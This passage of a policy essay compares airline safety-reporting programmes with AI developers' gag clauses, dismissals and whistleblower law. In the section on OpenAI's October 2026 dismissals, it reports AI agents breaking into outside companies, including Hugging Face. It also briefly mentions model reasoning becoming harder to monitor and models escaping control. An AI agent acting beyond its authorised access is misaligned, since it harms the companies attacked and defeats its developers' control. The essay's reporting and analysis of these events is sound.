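By 2023 the FAA counted more than 100,000 ASAP reports a year under more than 900 agreements, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). In 2010 there were 218 agreements. Reports per agreement fell by roughly half, perhaps because the newer programmes are at smaller companies. The programmes spread, but these figures don't show that individual employees became more willing to report.

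The share of "sole-source" reports is a more useful figure. In these, the airline and the FAA knew about the event only because the employee had told them. Mills puts the share at about 90 percent, which in 2009 would have meant about 40,000 reports of events that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Few other figures on internal reporting come as close to measuring what an employer would have missed. For *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), a report to Congress, the FAA asked airlines about the benefits of ASAPs. Their most common answer, consistent with Mills's figure, was that they obtained safety data they couldn't get any other way.

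The 90 percent figure doesn't show how many of these reports employees would have made without protection. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) cites an estimate that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. That is a guess by the Flight Safety Foundation, which publishes the magazine, and other supporters of such programmes. Measuring the effect would require removing the protection and counting the reports, which four airlines came close to doing between 2006 and 2009.

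### Four airlines whose pilots lost the programme

ASAP agreements used to expire every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew them. At four airlines, the pilots' programme stopped because the union and management couldn't agree on what the airline could do to a pilot who had filed a report.

| Airline | Stopped | Restored | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
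| Delta | December 2006 | January 2009 | Interviews and extra test flights for pilots who had reported |
| American | October 2008 | Agreement announced March 2009 | Discipline when the airline had learned of the event from another source |
| US Airways | December 2008 | By May 2009 | Whether pilots could report without fear of discipline |
| Comair | Late 2008 | Unclear; the airline had an ASAP by January 2011 | Action taken against pilots who had reported |

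The fullest account is the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). Delta's managers told the office's auditors that the union wanted a "hands-off" policy once a pilot had filed a report, and that the union considered even interviewing the pilot inappropriate. Many pilots at other airlines also saw extra training or a simulator test as punishment. An airline could reasonably reply that it can't fix a problem without asking what happened, and that a pilot who has made a dangerous mistake may need the training.

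The disagreement at American, where the first ASAP began in 1994, was about the gap in the limit on discipline. NBC DFW reported that the pilots' union accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. The programme ended during contract negotiations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008), so the union may also have been using the programme as leverage in those talks.

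The US Airways pilots' union withdrew from ASAP because the terms left discipline possible, even though a union spokesman conceded in Cranky Flier's *US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation* (2008) that the airline had not disciplined any pilot for something revealed in an ASAP report. This resembles Ruth's reaction to a clawback that her company has never used, although union leaders made the decision at US Airways and ordinary pilots may have been less worried.

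Little is known about what happened to reporting at the four airlines. The pilots' ASAP reports must have stopped, but nobody seems to have published how many reports the airlines received before, during and after the lapses, or whether pilots told their managers instead. Confidentiality rules prevented the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General from getting airlines' ASAP data, and the FAA had no national figures to give it. In *Testimony of Capt. Steve Dickson* (Dickson, 2009), a Delta executive told the Senate about the restored programme and said that Delta's safety programmes covered nearly 20,000 employees, but he gave no number of reports.

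NASA's records can't show whether pilots became less willing to report after losing their ASAP. Those pilots could still report to NASA, but NASA removes the names of airlines, so its records can't show a rise in reports from one airline. Many airlines also forwarded their ASAP reports to NASA, so a lapse in a program could reduce NASA's total even if pilots were just as willing to report.

The airlines' own files might allow a good test of whether the wording on discipline changes how much people report. The lapses affected pilots, while other groups had separate agreements. American started a programme for more than 18,000 flight attendants in January 2009, when its pilots had none. A researcher could check whether pilots' reports of every kind fell during the lapses, compared with those of mechanics and dispatchers at the same airline, and recovered afterwards. Until someone does this,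 the lapses are evidence of how much unions care about the wording, but only weak evidence that it affects reporting.

Most programmes survived these years, and 73 airlines had an ASAP in early 2009. In the FAA's report to Congress, airlines without one cited being too small or short of resources 13 times and a disagreement with a union only four times. GAO found that concern about sanctions, among other things, deterred full participation in the FAA's voluntary programmes.

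The lapses also started an argument about the renewal rule. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, told AeroSafety World that the problems probably wouldn't have come up without the rule. Rory Kay of the Air Line Pilots Association wanted to keep some form of renewal, because the programmes depend on trust, which new people have to rebuild. The FAA has since made all programmes continuous, with a review every two years, but any party can still withdraw at any time for any reason.

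A second threat was court-ordered disclosure. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed after trying to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. In the resulting litigation, a federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports because Congress could have made them confidential but never had. An employer's promise not to use a report against the person who wrote it therefore doesn't stop a court from ordering its release.

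### Boeing's reporting system

Like the airlines, Boeing has a strong regulator and large unions, but its main channel for safety concerns was a company system called Speak Up. Reports went to Boeing rather than to a committee that included the union and the FAA.

After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, the expert panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and confusion among staff about which reporting channel to use. It looked especially closely at the engineers who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, but the panel concluded that retaliation was still possible, including through salary decisions and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first. Ordinary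 pay decisions could therefore put these engineers' income at risk even without a clawback.

The panel relied on interviews, staff surveys and company documents, which are good evidence about internal reporting at Boeing but don't show how many concerns went unreported. Its report came out weeks after a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing said that Speak Up reports in the first two months of 2024 were up by more than 500 percent from the year before. External reports about Boeing to the FAA also rose sharply that year. The accident and the publicity probably increased both, so these figures don't show whether one kind of report substitutes for the other.

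Later evidence suggests that the pressure on certifying engineers was real. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, according to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed a certifying engineer to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the engineer believed the plane did not meet the standards.

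Boeing's staff do have a legal remedy. AIR21, a federal law from 2000, forbids retaliation against aviation workers who report safety violations to their employer or the government, and Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers' workers in 2020. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it protects someone who has told only her manager. The report has to concern a violation of an FAA rule or another federal aviation safety law, but aviation has so many detailed rules that most dangers will involve a violation of one.

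AIR21 helps an employee only after the company has retaliated. She has to complain to OSHA within 90 days, but a decision can take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a complaint in 2017 and was still waiting for a hearing when he died in March 2024. Under an ASAP, an employee knows before she reports what the company may not do.

### Does immunity protect careless people?

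In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak on a running engine. The two pilots at the controls filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline. Another FAA inspector, who thought the pilots had been reckless, complained to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The pilots received only warning letters, while the FAA's investigation led to a recommended $55,000 penalty for the airline.

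The auditors argued that ASAPs should not accept reports of accidents. Federal investigators look into every accident anyway, so granting immunity gives the authorities little new information. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with an investigator, but the auditors rejected this. The auditors had the better argument, because immunity is easiest to justify when it reveals something nobody would otherwise have known.

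The case doesn't show that ASAPs made pilots less careful. Accident investigators later listed the airline's poor training of contract mechanics among the contributing factors, which partly supports the committee's decision. Other evidence of abuse is limited. In FAA surveys of committee members, 16 to 50 percent said outsiders saw the process as a "get out of jail free" card, but no survey had more than 12 respondents.

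A more common problem may be that reports don't lead to fixes. The auditors found one airline where crews reported missed checklist items for three quarters in a row, and another with 310 reports in one quarter but only three safety improvements. Employees who see this may reasonably conclude that p is low, however well the agreement protects them.

A regulator can also become too friendly with a company. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told an FAA supervisor that 47 of its aircraft had missed a required inspection for cracks. It then reported the violation through a separate programme that treats companies leniently when they disclose their own violations. The aircraft kept carrying passengers for several days, and six turned out to have cracks. The supervisor falsely confirmed that Southwest had stopped flying them. He was close to a manager there who used to work for him. Mills and Reiss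 (2017) use the case in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* to show that trust can lead regulators to miss warning signs.

Unions have no role in that programme. Mills, Koliba and Reiss (2018), in *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet*, argue that giving unions a seat on ASAP committees helps prevent large-scale deception by companies and stops regulators from using reports to punish people. The argument is plausible, but it relies on case studies and on interviews with just over a dozen inspectors and airline officials. In El Paso, the union's presence did not correct the FAA representative's apparent conflict of interest, and he passed the other inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

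### What AI developers lack

Personal danger doesn't seem to be necessary for a reporting programme to exist. In early 2009, mechanics and dispatchers, who stay on the ground, had 87 of the 172 ASAP agreements, compared with 66 for pilots. Danger may still affect how many people use a programme. Pilots die in the crashes they fail to prevent, which gives them an unusually strong motive to report and is one reason to doubt that airline agreements would work elsewhere.

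The regulator's role is harder to replace. The FAA can offer Daniel immunity because it could otherwise take away his licence. AI researchers don't need a licence, so no agency has a similar penalty to waive. No government inspector has a standing right to read their internal reports either, and most of them have no union that could negotiate the terms, sit on a committee or walk out if the company breaks its promise. A developer could invite an outsider to review reports made through its own channel, but the developer would normally choose that person and could end the arrangement.

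Daniel admits his own mistake, and both the airline and the FAA want to know about it. Ruth would more often object to something her managers want to do, such as releasing a model on schedule, so immunity for her own errors would be worth little to her. A committee would also find it harder to reach a consensus on her report, because it is harder to establish that a model is too dangerous to release than that an aircraft was 500 feet too low.

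The ban on using a report as grounds for discipline is the part of an ASAP that would help Ruth most, and a company could write it into a contract without a regulator or a union. But the gap that caused the dispute at American could be much wider at an AI developer, which may have a record of every file she opened and every message she sent while preparing her warning. If the company could discipline her for anything in that record, it would have little need to use the report itself.

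## What frontier AI developers have put in their contracts

AI developers don't publish their employment contracts. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaked documents, lawsuits and people who left after a dispute, so the record probably overrepresents the harshest terms. It also covers public disclosure better than internal reporting, because outsiders don't hear about it when a current employee raises a concern with her manager.

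| Company | Non-disparagement clause | What the employee stood to lose | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For life, in the exit agreement | Vested equity | Dropped in May 2024, except where mutual |
| Anthropic | In severance agreements and some contracts outside the US | Severance pay | Taken out of standard agreements from June 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | For life, in the employment contracts of some London staff | Damages and legal costs if Google sued | Shortened for new hires in 2026; old contracts unchanged |
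| Meta | In at least one severance agreement | $50,000 for each breach | None known |
| xAI | None has become public | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI's exit agreement

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), an article in Vox, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. The article gave these terms as the reason former employees said so little about the company. Jan Leike at first posted only "I resigned" when he and the other leader of an OpenAI team working on long-term AI safety resigned in May 2024.

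Vox published the underlying documents five days later. In a letter, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested "units", its version of shares. The release came with the secrecy and non-disparagement terms. Companies ordinarily pay for such promises with severance, but OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned.

It also gave them little time to sign. In two cases the offer expired after seven days. One employee who asked for another week got an email repeating the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received a warning that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

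Another former employee turned down the first version and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, this time threatening to bar him from future tender offers if he didn't sign. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them, so this threat was nearly as serious as cancellation. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

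The broadest powers were in the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI employees' equity. OpenAI could choose who took part in share sales. It could also reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". This power over vested equity was the term most closely connected to internal reports. In the earlier example, Ruth could lose vested shares over an internal report only if she was dismissed and a dispute about her exit agreement followed, and she put the chance of that at 1 percent. Under OpenAI's documents, dismissal and a decision by the company would have been enough. If that raised her estimate to 5 percent, her total expected cost would rise from $80,000 to $160,000, which is more than the $150,000 her report is worth to her, so she would keep quiet. However, few employees are likely to have read the incorporation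 documents of a holding company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, which was most of his family's wealth. He apparently valued being free to criticise the company more than the money. Most of the former employees in Vox's reporting signed.

### What Altman said and what he had signed

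After Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Sources close to the company told Piper that it was a change as they understood it.

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

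The documents made this harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which were dated 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day demand.

Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared, so a signature doesn't prove that they have read one. But in a court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of a lawsuit against OpenAI, so he wasn't a neutral witness. Still, his reaction matters because any later promise not to use a power would reassure only people who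 trust the person making it.

In a memo to former employees on 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed the exit papers. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. A fair reason for excepting these clauses is that someone who bargained for the company's silence may want to keep it. But people who negotiate such terms are more likely to be senior or to have left after a conflict, and they may have the most to tell. OpenAI didn't say how many people had mutual clauses.

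The memo also left open whether all former employees would be allowed to sell their shares. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell "at the same price", but that didn't guarantee that all of them could sell. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its policy to let former staff take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

Outsiders found it hard to check who was free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay from that summer, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to a way for websites to signal that they have received a secret government warrant. A site posts a statement that it has never received one, and deletes the statement if it does. Similarly, former employees who were free could say so, and readers could draw conclusions about those who stayed silent. The inference is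 weak, because someone who has been free since May may simply not want to discuss a former employer.

### The letter and the complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

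The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they were worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent employees from criticising them over risks, and to stop using vested equity to punish those who did. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and for more tolerance of open criticism in general.

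Their last and most contentious request was that companies promise not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after those other routes had failed. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and should first use a good internal process if the company had created one. This resembles Lobel's position in that employees can go outside the company when internal reporting fails. But Ruth and her manager would probably disagree about whether it had failed, and information can't be made secret again if she turns out to be wrong.

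A month later the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clause had no exception for reports to the SEC. The SEC had already penalised BlueLinx, KBR and NeuStar for similar terms.

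OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC doesn't seem to have published any order against the company. The complaint is the only part of the OpenAI case that mainly concerns external reports.

### Silence outside and inside OpenAI

There is good evidence that OpenAI's terms reduced public criticism, although nobody has counted the people who would otherwise have spoken. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that hundreds of former employees had lost the ability to criticise the company. The contract did not cause all of the silence. At least one prominent former employee felt able to talk: Leike said within days of leaving that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

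There is much less evidence about internal reports. The exit agreement forbade people to mention it, so many current employees didn't know it existed. For this reason, it probably did little to stop OpenAI staff from telling a manager about a problem for most of the period from 2019 to 2024.

The leverage argument suggests that the clause could still have made managers less responsive, lowering p, the chance that a report changes anything, even for an employee who didn't know about the clause. But the argument requires managers to know about it, and Altman said that even he did not.

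The equity itself may have influenced people who still worked at OpenAI more than the exit papers did. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and the vast majority of staff threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* links the outcome to money, since employees' equity would be worth millions under Altman's commercial strategy. Regardless of the exit terms, an employee who raised a safety concern that might slow the company down would have done so among hundreds of colleagues with a reason to hope she was wrong.

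### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's terms became public soon after OpenAI's. By the summer of 2024, there were claims that it had paid at least one departing employee to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded in July. He confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. A person who refused to sign would therefore have lost severance pay she hadn't yet received, a much smaller threat than OpenAI's. McCandlish conceded that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against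 anyone who raised safety concerns.

In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The policy describes how the company will manage the risks of its models. Under the commitment, any agreement with a non-disparagement clause must let the signer raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

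The second half of that promise addresses the oddest feature of the OpenAI case, which was that staff couldn't warn each other about what they would have to sign. The first half is narrower than a complete ban. Suppose Ruth leaves Anthropic under an agreement of this kind and tells a reporter that a senior manager misleads his own staff. She might see that as a safety concern, while the company's lawyers might see it as a personal attack. Anthropic can also revise its policy, whereas it would be bound if it deleted the term from a signed contract. The commitment doesn't cover NDAs, so Ruth could publicly call the testing careless but couldn't publish the test results.

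The exchange provides no evidence that any Anthropic employee withheld an internal report. Employees receive severance agreements when they are leaving and have little chance left to report concerns internally.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Some Google DeepMind staff in London made the promise when they were hired, so it applied throughout their employment and for the rest of their lives. The Washington Post reported this on 3 November 2026 after reviewing one employment contract and interviewing two current employees, who were anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). One contract is limited evidence about a large company, and Google hasn't disclosed how many people have the clause.

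The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She objected to Google's cloud computing contract with Israel and later to its agreement with the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over existing military contracts, not a speculative catastrophe. Her complaint was about Google's customers rather than a dangerous model, but she used the same routes Ruth would.

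*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how a Google employee first raised her concerns internally. In the summer of 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, where, she said, those containing the word "genocide" were deleted for aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues signed a petition to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal, which went ahead. She resigned on 20 October 2026 and began speaking to journalists.

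Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Losing her job was already part of c in the earlier inequality. The lifetime clause added the possible cost of a lawsuit, which had no obvious upper limit because Google could spend far more on lawyers than she could. Her case shows that the clause caused fear, although she spoke anyway.

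Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that her interviews led other staff to check their own contracts, where they found the same restriction. Many had agreed to it as a condition of employment and had perhaps forgotten. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). One employee said that even if no court would uphold the clause, it served "to basically intimidate people".

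Google quickly made concessions. An executive told British staff that the company doesn't enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the clause no longer continues after employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

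Staff whose contracts already contain the clause want Google to delete it. They are in a similar position to Ruth's colleague with $6 million in shares, who stayed silent when the company promised not to use a clawback but kept it in the contract. British law would void the clause for a protected disclosure, but an employee has to decide whether her disclosure qualifies before she makes it. Much of what Liguori said was moral criticism, which might not qualify.

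New contracts still restrict public criticism by current staff, and Google's assurance covered only people who leave. This restriction is less unusual, because most employers expect staff not to attack them in the press. But a DeepMind employee who wants to warn the public has to resign first, and then loses access to the information that would keep her warnings up to date.

Two other cases suggest that the clause wasn't the main obstacle inside the company. One former employee wrote in Transformer, a publication about AI, about drafting a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms for the Pentagon deal. It reached Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior people reviewed it, and the senior staff never replied. The employee had succeeded in escalating the proposal, and no change to the employment contract would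 have fixed the lack of a reply.

Another DeepMind engineer has brought a claim in a British employment tribunal. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*, the engineer alleges that Google retaliated over leaflets and emails to colleagues that criticised its military work. This is so far only the engineer's account, but if the tribunal upholds it, staff would have more reason to fear protesting internally than the lifetime clause gives them, because that clause covers what they say in public.

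### Meta and xAI

Companies that promise not to enforce a clause are asking staff to believe that it is harmless. Meta, which develops AI models and runs Facebook and Instagram, has enforced this kind of clause.

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook until the company dismissed her in 2017. She says the dismissal was retaliation for reporting sexual harassment by her boss. Meta says that she performed poorly and that an investigation found her allegations unfounded. When she left, she signed a severance agreement with non-disparagement and arbitration clauses. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, which accuses senior executives of serious misconduct.

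Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who ordered her the day after the book came out to stop promoting it and disparaging the company. He considered whether she had probably broken her promise, but didn't decide whether the book was true. Judges in the United States are usually very reluctant to stop someone from speaking before a trial, so the arbitration clause gave Meta a faster remedy than it could have expected in court.

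The order didn't bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, and the book became a bestseller. It didn't stop her from giving evidence to a Senate subcommittee that April, which counts as an external report, but she couldn't promote the book. In September 2025 a British member of parliament told the House of Commons that she faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta responded that she hadn't had to pay anything so far.

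At that rate, 20 interviews would put $1 million at risk. Her case didn't involve a warning about AI, and she had complained inside the company before she signed the severance agreement. It is mainly relevant to q, an employee's estimate of the chance that the company will act on a clause, because people at other companies can now point to a large technology firm that did so eight years after the employee left.

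Much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. No leaked contract seems to show whether it uses non-disparagement clauses. In February 2025 an employee, Benjamin De Kraker, posted his personal ranking of AI models for coding, which placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below several rivals. He said the company told him to delete the post or lose his job, because it considered his acknowledgement that Grok 3 existed a leak of confidential information. Musk had already discussed the model publicly. De Kraker resigned. His post didn't raise a safety concern, and this is only his account, but it suggests that a company may be able to interpret "confidential" broadly.

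### Why developers keep secrets

Frontier AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than most employers. A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model and remove its safeguards, so a careless or disloyal employee could give a dangerous tool to criminals or a hostile government. Details of a safety test can also be dangerous if they explain how to get a model's help with a weapon. Developers also need to protect users' private conversations.

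Frontier AI developers are also ordinary commercial rivals. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying trade secrets before taking a job at OpenAI. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may fit in a few pages of notes or in someone's memory.

These arguments support an NDA and limits on who can open which files. They give little support to a ban on criticism, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how to rebuild its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all cut back their non-disparagement terms while keeping their confidentiality rules, which suggests that they also see a difference between criticism and disclosure. The harder disputes are therefore now about confidentiality.

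### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into several companies, most seriously Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, examine its internal records of what had happened. On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access.

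About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up.

OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of violations but gave no specifics. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once. In an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

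Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on 8 October. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that the abruptness of the dismissals was frightening their former colleagues. They denied leaking a story about a new model design that would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Online, they also called the stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext.

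| | What the employee says OpenAI gave as the reason | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

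OpenAI told Forlini that it hadn't linked the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR, but Korbak says a manager gave him that reason in person. OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which could mean that this work was part of the mishandling.

Neither version is easy to dismiss. Three people lost their jobs at about the same time, two of them had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company, and by their account none received written reasons. But OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information or exposing the employees' private lives. It had also just given METR unusual access, which would be odd if it wanted to keep evaluators out. Korbak and colleagues also note that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition for pacing that summer. If the company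 punished people simply for speaking about safety, it could have punished hundreds of others, though signing a petition with many colleagues is much safer than talking to an auditor alone.

Most of the disputed communication doesn't fit neatly into internal reports, external reports or public disclosures, because METR was an outside organisation that OpenAI had invited in, not a regulator or a newspaper. This left more room for disagreement about what staff could tell it. Korbak and colleagues say the internal rules for the investigation were still being written while it was going on.

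The letter's claim that colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns is the most relevant to internal reporting. It comes from former employees with a grievance, and nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after October. The claim is still plausible, because staff had seen three colleagues lose their jobs without learning which rule they had broken, and would have to guess how to avoid the same result.

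### How a confidentiality rule becomes the reason for a dismissal

Suppose Ruth's NDA covers nearly everything she handles at work, and her job includes discussing test results with outside evaluators. The written rules are out of date, so she and her teammates go by custom. They send drafts and answer questions in chat, leaving out whatever seems sensitive. Almost all of them have technically broken the NDA at some point, and nobody minds.

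Ruth writes a memo arguing against a launch. Her company then checks her messages, finds a draft she sent to an evaluator without formal approval, and dismisses her for mishandling confidential information. The breach is real, but the company might not have looked for it if she had supported the launch.

A Californian employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason. But if Ruth sues for retaliation and shows that a legally protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A documented breach of the NDA helps it do that. Her best reply would be to show that teammates who sent similar drafts and raised no objections still have their jobs. The company holds those records, and she might find them harder to get in arbitration.

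In an earlier, similar dispute, Google locked the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 while she was publicly criticising its treatment of her former colleague Timnit Gebru. Google said that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with outside accounts (Fortune, 2021). It dismissed her the next month. If Google's description was accurate, most companies would have investigated, whatever her opinions.

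Leopold Aschenbrenner's case concerns internal reporting more directly. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He later said on a podcast that he had sent the board a memo on the company's weak security, received a formal warning for it, and then lost his job over a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI said the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. If his account is right, OpenAI warned him for raising a concern with its own board, and no NDA should prevent that.

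Wang's dismissal might also discourage other employees from reporting mistakes such as an accidental click, and the company would then learn less about its own security failures. By her account, she told the executive about her mistake almost immediately. Under an airline's safety reporting agreement, the employer couldn't have used that admission to discipline her, although it could have used its own computer logs. OpenAI doesn't appear to have had a comparable rule.

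Clearer rules would help with some of this. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. A written list of what Ruth could send to an evaluator, and who had to approve it, would let her prove that she had followed the rules. It would also make it easier for her employer to defend dismissing her if she hadn't.

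## AI whistleblower laws and the developers' own reporting policies

Lawmakers have started to write rules for people in Ruth's position, and the leading developers have adopted reporting policies. Both deal mainly with internal and external reports and give little protection to public disclosures. Nobody seems to have measured whether staff speak up more because of these rules and policies. The evidence so far is their wording, the companies' answers to questionnaires and a few interviews with insiders.

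### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Ruth tests models for dangerous abilities, so she almost certainly qualifies. This should help with the problem of duty speech, because her employer could hardly argue that the law excludes people who do the job it describes. But an engineer on another team who happens to see that someone has altered Ruth's results may not qualify, and would have to rely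 on section 1102.5, the general California statute. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, had a broader definition of employees, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If an employee has good grounds to think that a model could help someone release a virus in a city, the law protects the warning even if the company has broken no rule. The law doesn't protect a warning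 that a model could help a poisoner kill 20 people, because that is below the 50-person threshold.

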